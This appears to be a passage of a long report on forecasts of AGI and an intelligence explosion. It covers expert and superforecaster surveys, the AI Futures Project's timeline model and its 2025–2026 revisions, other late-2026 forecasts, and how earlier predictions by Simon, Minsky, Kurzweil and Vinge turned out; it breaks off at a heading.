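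Experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of changing society by 2040 at least as much as agriculture did, but their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by then. The gap may partly reflect the use of averages for one set of figures and medians for the other, since averages rise more when a few people give very high answers. Some panelists may also think AI could change society that much without being able to replace professionals in every office job.

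The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. The average level experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 percent. Superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

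The shift is real but modest, given how much AI changed in those nine months. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one. Forecasters who adjust slowly may be right to ignore the excitement, or they may be failing to keep up with events. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters and AI experts have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

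On METR's time horizon for software tasks, the median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The experts and superforecasters were three years apart on AGI, and both expected it about two decades after the software milestone. They evidently think that a system that can reliably do a day's programming is still far from replacing professionals in general, which is another form of the doubt about the fourth premise.

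### What the middle answer leaves out

The panel's experts disagree more than the medians suggest. In 2025, LEAP asked them for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. According to the *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the most confident quarter put it at 81 percent or more, and the least confident quarter at 30 percent or less. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026, which settled the question fourteen years before the deadline.

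The spread for AGI is similar. The median expert's conditional quartiles, 2039 and 2065, describe one typical person's uncertainty, not the disagreement between that person and a colleague who expects AGI in 2029 or never. A substantial minority takes dates close to those of the AI companies quite seriously, which a reader would not learn from the statement that "experts expect AGI in 2050."

Later waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, on catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracy. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10 and describes the benefits panelists foresee if progress is rapid, including a ten-year increase in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine can't yet eradicate. The spring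 dates therefore remain LEAP's main figures for AGI, and they predate METR's November assessment by six months.

### Researchers on automating their own work

None of these surveys asked at length about the mechanism that is supposed to produce a singularity. A few smaller projects have.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had recently worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

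These proportions are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and seven out of eight did not take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, others at workshops on related subjects, and the rest through personal contacts and recommendations, so people who had never thought about the subject had little chance of being included. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the proportions.

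Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes on parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs whole cycles of research. They disagreed about whether the last step needs a breakthrough. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones. Kirgis and colleagues observed something similar a year later, when AI agents abandoned promising hypotheses after poor tests. Eleven mentioned limited computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data.

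Sixteen participants doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive. Some of them were also among the twenty who considered automated research a grave risk. The two views are compatible because AI that makes research several times faster could be dangerous without causing explosive growth.

The sharpest division was between company and university researchers. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they discussed recursive self-improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. One doctoral student said an academic who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

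People at the companies explain the disagreement by saying that they have watched AI overcome one supposed barrier after another, often before the public could see it. Skeptics reply that believers are more likely to work at these companies, which also need to impress investors. Both explanations are plausible, so it would be unwise to settle the question by counting how many people hold each view. Company researchers have better information about unreleased models, and that advantage may grow. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI capable of doing AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep such AI internal, outside forecasters will be judging progress by older models.

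In the interviews, participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread skepticism there about an intelligence explosion. In all three AI Impacts surveys, however, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly earlier than those who had studied in North America. The two findings concern different events, and many of the Asian graduates may work outside Asia, but together they are a reason not to treat a few conversations as the opinion of a country.

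A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up if each of several hypothetical results of tests on AI came true. This design separates two disagreements that ordinary timeline questions mix together. One person may doubt that AI will ever pass such a test, while another expects it to pass soon but thinks that little will follow. The pilot can show that the method works, but 18 participants are too few to establish what experts believe.

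In its fourth wave, at the end of 2025, LEAP asked questions meant to reveal whether people expected an explosion of AI capabilities, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Most of the questions concerned indirect signs. The median expert thought that the leading AI companies would be worth $20 million per employee at the end of 2030, about 40 percent more than in 2025, and that by then very large data centers would have 2.6 times the capacity of 2024.

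Those forecasts describe fast but not runaway growth. Yet the same panel gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. Such companies could hardly exist unless AI did nearly all of their work. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also matched the panel's median forecast for 2030 on a hard programming benchmark. These indirect signs are too ambiguous to show whether the panelists believed in a self-improvement loop.

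Prominent researchers have also stated their views outside surveys. In a September 2026 paper on intelligence explosions, Chan and colleagues write that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. In some of their tentative extrapolations, AI is completing research projects by mid-2028 that would take people months.

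That is far from the 5 percent chance by 2033 that the median researcher gave in 2023. The contrast shows that some of the most respected people in AI now support the first premise and give a date for it. It does not measure how much the field has changed its mind, because people join a paper like this when they already agree with it. Even these supporters do not make the full claim. They treat an intelligence explosion after automation as a serious possibility, and they add that superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

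## What published timeline forecasts predict and how they are made

Surveys seldom collect the reasoning behind the dates people give, but some forecasters publish both, usually as a model whose assumptions readers can inspect and change. The AI Futures Project, whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has explained its model in unusual detail and revises its dates every few months. In November 2026, everyone who signed its latest update thought AI would probably take over AI research during 2027. Less than three months earlier, one of them, Eli Lifland, had not expected AI to take over even the programming until about 2030.

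The project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower events. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) passes a similar test for research as a whole. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the best human specialists at nearly all mental work.

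The tests for AC and SAR compare AI alone with people alone. A company could prefer the AI and still get more done with both, so reaching SAR would not prove that human researchers could no longer contribute.

### How the model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the leading AI company. It projects growth in the company's computing power and research staff, then uses these projections to calculate how fast effective compute will rise. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. The model repeats the simulation many times with different settings to produce a spread of dates. Data support some of the settings, and the project describes the others as intuitive guesses.

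To predict when AI will reach a given ability, the model also needs a measured trend. The December 2025 version used METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The forecaster decides how long a task AI must complete with 80 percent reliability before it could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo chose three years at the time. The model then extends the trend to that length to estimate the effective compute required.

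The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, takes ten doublings. At a steady 5.5 months each, they take 55 months. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter, ten doublings take only 36 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite by month 55.

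The project prefers an accelerating trend. An AI that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. That is a fair reason to expect the trend to accelerate at some point, but it doesn't show when. With Kokotajlo's other settings held fixed, the accelerating trend led to AC in 2029 and the steady trend in 2034. When he kept the steady trend but used the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the date was 2030.

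Kokotajlo thought those faster recent doublings could be the start of the upward bend, but he thought it more likely that companies had begun to use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. Companies couldn't keep increasing that amount at the same rate once reinforcement learning took up most of the computing power used for training, so he expected the trend to slow again.

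The next stage of the model, after AC, covers what the project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Automated programming lets a company set up experiments sooner, but its supply of chips still limits how many it can run. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland estimated in 2026 that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. The time between AC and SAR depends largely on how quickly AI's research taste improves from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's.

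There was no long record of AI's research taste to extrapolate, so the project looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on various other measures. This analogy could mislead, because AI tends to improve fastest where a program can check the answer, and it may take months to find out whether an experiment was a good choice.

The last stage simulates what happens once AI does all the research. An intelligence explosion occurs if each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. With the central settings of December 2025, each doubling would have taken 20 percent longer than the last if better taste were the only driver, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the simple model of returns to research. In the project's central case, therefore, the feedback loop weakens unless the company adds chips, although the doublings got shorter in 38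 percent of simulations.

The company does add chips in the model, so Lifland still gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years, and a 30 percent chance within one. Those figures also rely on a conversion from skill at AI research to general ability, which the project calls "very rough". People who doubt the singularity argument's fourth premise doubt that conversion.

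### From *AI 2027* to August 2026

The project became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes month by month how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its programming and then its research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story, published on 3 April 2025, has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races ahead.

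The title of *AI 2027* refers to the year its forecasters thought most likely, though many readers took it as the date they expected. If someone gives an event a 20 percent chance in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and smaller chances in every year after that, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably happen later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028 and that others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

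The medians have moved several times since:

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder, slightly stronger than AC (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

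In December 2025 the forecasters moved their dates later, mainly because they found faults in their earlier work. With middle settings and an accelerating trend, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted it in December 2031. The project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller predicted speedup from AI that helps with research before it can fully automate programming. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and a bug exaggerated how much partly automated research would speed up progress. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added about a year, as did the need for computing power to run experiments. Updated settings, mostly for the time horizon, added the remaining year.

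These corrections were sensible, and the project was open about them, but they also show that the early date relied partly on mistakes. The project said the corrections changed its views more than anything that had happened in AI since April.

In spring, new evidence moved the forecast dates earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because newly tested models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he required for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings his forecast for AC forward by about six months. The lower requirement is a judgment about what the measurements mean, and another forecaster could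 keep it at three years after seeing the same model.

The AI Futures Project also compares its scenario with actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They calculated that if that pace continued, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, the project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent.

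According to a criticism quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the 65 percent average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. On the measure closest to a self-improvement loop, how much AI was speeding up AI research, progress had reached only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted. The project later explained that part of this shortfall came from lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of the scenario.

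### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August the forecasters were uneasy about relying on the time horizon, because they disagreed about the shape of the trend and weren't sure that any finite task length corresponded to AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two alternatives. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that seems right for a company with an AC. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

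The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that corresponds to AC, and T the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles, the wait is

T × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Those estimates imply a 19-fold increase, or about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

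Each of those three numbers is uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, which implies a doubling time of only two months. The forecasters corrected for an unusually strong new model and got 3.5 months, which would bring AC forward to November 2027. But the present uplift might be much lower than 2. METR's troubled experiment with programmers produced figures between 1.04 and 1.2. A starting uplift of 1.2, with Kokotajlo's other numbers, puts AC in May 2029.

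In the full model, all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for AC, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same person chose the settings for each method, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored settings that confirmed their existing beliefs. The three trends also measure the effects of the same AI models, so an unusually good release raises all of them.

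The forecasters did not claim much precision. Lifland gave AC a 10 percent chance by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model's near 90 percent chance of AC by 2035 was too confident and lowered it to 80 percent. They also slowed the takeoff in their forecasts somewhat to account for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, a delay Ord calls the generation time.

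### The November update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR in 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland changed his forecast more, and now expected AI to take over all of AI research at least two years before the date he had given in August for it to take over programming alone.

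METR estimates a 1.9-fold pace of progress and guesses at AI's share of the change. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, the closely related measure of research uplift had lagged further behind the scenario than almost any other measure. Either AI's contribution jumped within nine months, or the estimates of it are very noisy, or both.

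They used six methods to get from this speed-up to a date:

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI progress continues at its recent pace, without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each new point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
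| Labor uplift | Exponential growth in how much staff say AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Software improvement feeds on itself, and superintelligence follows in about a year | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered full model | Simulations that match METR's estimates | February 2027 |

Most of these six calculations use data from one company, so they don't amount to six independent pieces of evidence. Davidson's model also assumes that an intelligence explosion will happen, so it can't support the claim that one will.

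The research-taste extrapolation is the hardest to dismiss because it does not assume an intelligence explosion. In August, the project's model assumed that the leading AI gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in METR's data, Anthropic's models went from gaining about 15 points a year to about 29 on Anthropic's own version of the index. At the new pace, a gap of 30 points closes in about one year instead of two. Someone who rejects the second premise of the singularity argument could still accept this extrapolation and expect SAR soon.

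Such a person would also have to believe that research taste improves in step with benchmark scores. METR's estimate mainly concerns well-specified tasks. When Kirgis and colleagues left agents alone with open research questions, the agents did the engineering well but showed poor judgment. Those agents ran on older models. In August, Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

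The filtered model gives the earliest date. Lifland and colleagues took their existing simulations, kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, and found that half of these reached SAR by February 2027. In the median case, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's by September. That seems too early, given that METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to model training on its own. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because the acceleration after May had to be less steep.

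All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. The project adopted this kind of condition explicitly only in August, after its members realized that some had been assuming it and others hadn't thought about it, so the earlier forecasts are not strictly comparable. The condition matters more now that the heads of several AI companies have called for a slowdown. If someone gives SAR a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, but sees a 25 percent chance that companies or governments will delay it past the end of the year, the overall chance falls to 45 percent, and arrival in 2027 goes from likely to unlikely. Lifland and colleagues want such a delay because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe.

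### How far to trust one report

Lifland and colleagues say that several kinds of evidence influenced them, METR's report most of all, and that their model had not predicted what the report found. In the August forecasts, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November.

A result that surprising can mean the world has changed, the model was bad, or the measurement is wrong. Suppose that, before seeing the findings, a forecaster gives the acceleration a 4 percent chance. The forecaster also thinks METR would publish findings like these 60 percent of the time if the acceleration were real, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the acceleration would be real in 40, and 24 of those would lead to the report. It would be absent in the other 960, and 96 of those would also lead to the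 report. Once the report is published, the chance that the acceleration is real would therefore be 24 in 120, or 20 percent.

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show that filtering ignores uncertainty about the 1.7 figure. The method keeps only the simulations that match it, even though the figure depends partly on a guess by METR and on evidence that the public cannot see.

The forecasters could answer, probably with some truth, that 4 percent was too low. If their model was wrong about how quickly AI would start to help, nobody should use its old predictions to discount new evidence. But they looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion about what it was. The filtered simulations come from the same model, so if the fault is in its structure, selecting the ones that happened to get November right won't fix it.

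Tadepalli thinks AI's true contribution is smaller. He infers from OpenAI's survey that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with AI, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. He expects the real figure to be only somewhat higher. He argues that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models, and he suspects the researchers would disagree. If AI's contribution is as small as he suggests, there is little reason to abandon the August dates.

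Tadepalli's other evidence comes from Google DeepMind. He and many others had thought it was becoming uncompetitive because OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with their research. Then its new Gemini models did very well on benchmarks. If AI assistance now determined who makes progress, a company with weaker assistants should have fallen further behind. He admits a gap in this argument, since public models reveal little about what each company uses internally.

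Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months, and forecasters should not have waited for METR to confirm it before changing their minds. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. This is close to what the project's forecasters believe, but he does not claim that a single index revealed something new.

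### Other forecasts of late 2026

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, gave three lectures and was interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's forecast. Patel had just published his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, which he introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

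| Forecaster | Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | 13 November | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | by 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | by 18 November | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government | one in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November | Intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | over 50 percent before 2029 |
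| Erdil | 27 November | The same | about 20 percent before 2029 |

Christiano's forecast is the most startling, because the event is so extreme and he used to be known for arguing that AI would take off slowly. It is also hard to compare with the others. An AI could match top experts at every desk job and still be unable to overthrow anyone, so a one-in-three chance of his event may be a more aggressive forecast than a 50% chance of TED-AI.

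Patel gives no probability, but he explains why his forecast changed. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He then saw AI's progress in fields where a program can check the answers, above all mathematics, and concluded that AI research was similar enough for AI to make comparable progress there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, and says he has argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic abilities to learn. His forecast therefore depends on the fourth premise, that automated researchers will develop the abilities today's models lack.

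These forecasts are not independent. Most of them came out less than a month after METR's report, and the forecasters read and interview each other. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. When several of these forecasters change their dates at once, most of the change may come from a single piece of evidence they have all read.

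Public forecasting sites draw on a wider group. Volunteers submit probabilities on Metaculus, which combines them, and bet play money on Manifold. At the end of 2025, an aggregate of the two sites' forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Questions on these sites define AGI differently, so the aggregate combines forecasts of easier and harder milestones. It predates METR's report and everything that led the forecasters to revise their estimates in November, but its date was already two decades earlier than the median expert's in LEAP's spring 2026 survey.

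### How some forecasters reach later dates

Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he gives a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Patel, who expected a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo, found that they agreed on a lot. Both think the chance of such an explosion is high enough that governments need a plan. Erdil also made predictions that anyone can check within about a year. By 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and AI that can control robots to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

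An older family of models, which gives somewhat later dates than the AI Futures Project, estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with the abilities of a human brain, then projects when companies will have that much. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model adds the effect of AI automating part of the research, and with his original settings it predicted AGI in 2040. Chips and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with newer data the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model by Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. Much of the difference between a forecast of 2040 and one of 2030 can therefore come from measurable growth rates rather than disagreement about how intelligence works.

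Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, use a method that rules out a singularity in the foreseeable future. They count the notable AI systems that researchers had built by each year from 1950 to 2023, and describe the total as a sum of S-shaped curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm about AI:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

For each wave, aᵢ is the number of systems it will eventually add, mᵢ is the year in which it grows fastest, and wᵢ measures how spread out it is. The best fit has three waves. The current one grows fastest in mid-2024, adds about 1,665 systems in total, and is 97 percent complete by 2040. A count of AI papers gives a similar curve that fades a few years earlier. Jin and colleagues conclude that AI based on deep learning will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless someone makes a fundamental breakthrough, though they expect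 a new wave will probably follow, as happened twice before.

The choice of formula largely determines the forecast, because a sum of three S-shaped curves always levels off, whatever the data, just as a steady exponential always keeps growing. The data also end in 2023, before the supposed midpoint of the current wave, so the height of the ceiling is extrapolated from the first half of the curve, which looks most like exponential growth.

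Jin and colleagues tested other formulas. A plain exponential fits much worse, which counts against the idea that AI has grown at one steady rate since 1950. But the log-periodic power law, a formula developed to describe financial bubbles, fits the total almost exactly as well as the three waves do. The two get 168.9 and 168.6 on a standard score that penalizes complicated formulas, where lower is better. In the log-periodic formula, growth speeds up toward a critical date, so the 70 years of data are about equally compatible with a ceiling and with something that resembles a singularity.

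The larger problem is that the model counts notable systems without measuring what they can do. A system from 1960 and a far more capable one from 2023 each add one to the total. If a company's AI began to improve itself rapidly, it might add only a few systems to the list, and the curve could keep flattening.

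## How earlier predictions and surveys turned out

Nobody can score the forecasts of late 2026 yet, but people have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive for nearly seventy years, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The famous predictions gave dates that were far too early. In the past few years, careful forecasters have more often predicted that particular abilities, especially in mathematics and programming, would arrive later than they did.

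### Dates that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists that forecast along with these broader ones:

| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 |
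| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century" is "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will be substantially solved" | about 1997 |
| Minsky, 1970 | "A machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | "Computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010" | about 2010 |

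Simon and Minsky made their predictions without qualification and were wrong by decades, although Minsky later disputed the wording that *Life* magazine printed in 1970. Good claimed only that his machine was more likely than not, so a single miss is weaker evidence against his judgment. Moravec, a roboticist, projected when growing computing power would match the brain's. Computers reached that power roughly when he predicted, but they did not yet have the abilities he expected.

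The catalogue can't be used to calculate an error rate because it sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", with no category for forecasts that came true. Some of its verdicts are also debatable. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The catalogue counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists has grown. That growth suggests hospitals haven't replaced their radiologists, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than they do.

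Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year". 2025 ended without an AI that most people would describe that way, and even in November 2026 Hong found that none of six leading models met an employee's standard on ordinary office work. At Davos in January 2026, Musk gave a new deadline of the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, which was again one or two years away. He has never said how to measure "smarter", so he could also cite the Riemann hypothesis as evidence that he was right.

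### Kurzweil and Vinge

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to check, because many of them contain a number. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second.

| Kurzweil's forecast in 2005 | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's capacity | 2010 | Reached in 2011 by Japan's K computer |
| $1,000 buys the same capacity | about 2020 | Missed |
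| Brain scans lead to an effective model of human intelligence | mid-2020s | Missed |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |
| Machines compute more than all living human brains | early 2030s | Open |
| The singularity | 2045 | Open |

The second forecast missed by a wide margin. A $699 graphics card from 2020 did about 3 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second, so $1,000 bought roughly 4 × 10¹³, less than 1/200 of the forecast amount. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use would make the gap several times smaller but would not close it. The brain model is further off. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain. It has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

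In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such tests in 2025 with five-minute conversations, and judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's public bet that a machine will pass by 2029 requires two-hour conversations, so his forecast remains open but looks likely to come true. The archive also includes a quotation from him, dated 1999, predicting that computers would routinely pass the test by 2019. Either he later moved the date by ten years or, more likely, the archive has the wrong year for the quotation.

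Kurzweil's dates have held up more consistently than his reasoning. He was right that cheap computing power would matter enormously, but he expected engineers to reach machine intelligence by scanning the brain and copying how it works. Companies instead trained networks on text. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have got the date right partly by luck, so his success would be a poor reason to trust his prediction for 2045.

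In 1993, Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." That deadline passed in 2023, apparently unmet. In the same paper, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the 2030 limit is still four years away. The thirty-year forecast is hard to prove wrong because it promised only the means. If somebody builds a superhuman system in 2028 with methods that already existed in 2023, the forecast could still be defended as correct.

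### Milestones that came early

The AI Impacts surveys provide a better test of forecasts than any single forecaster's reputation. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about human-level AI and 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

| Task | Even odds, according to the 2023 survey | Position in late 2026 |
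|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | by 2028 | Reached |
| Solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics | more than ten years away | Reached in November 2026 |
| Produce a machine-learning research paper | more than ten years away | Agents failed in a controlled test |
| Fold laundry | within ten years | Not yet at human speed |

The mathematics forecast was badly wrong. Solving a Millennium Prize problem was one of only six tasks that the researchers put more than a decade away, and Alpöge and Claude solved one three years later. The website task also came early, though by a smaller margin, since by March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which are both harder. Writing a research paper was another of the six late tasks. Kirgis and colleagues had agents attempt it, and reviewers rejected both papers. Laundry, the only physical job in the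 table, hasn't come early either.

Researchers have also made forecasts that, by their own later judgment, were too optimistic. Of the 18 tasks that the survey covered in 2016, 15 had later expected dates in 2023 and only 3 had earlier ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for individual tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier. Forecasts of a broad, distant event evidently shift much more easily than forecasts of a specific task.

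The method also makes some answers impossible to score, because the curve fitted to each person's answers allows only future dates. A task that AI could already do on the day of the survey still receives a future date. Writing a good high-school history essay was arguably one such task.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students, provides the clearest example of AI reaching a milestone earlier than forecast. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, a gold-medal score. Three years earlier, in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts typically expected a gold medal in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. On average, the experts gave it an 8.6 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

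Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is zero. The experts' average scored 0.84 and the superforecasters' 0.95, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. One question isn't enough to rank the two groups, but people with very different outlooks made the same mistake. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, who then expected gradual progress, put the chance at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky, who expected sudden jumps, put it at 16 percent or a little more.

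### The time horizon in 2026

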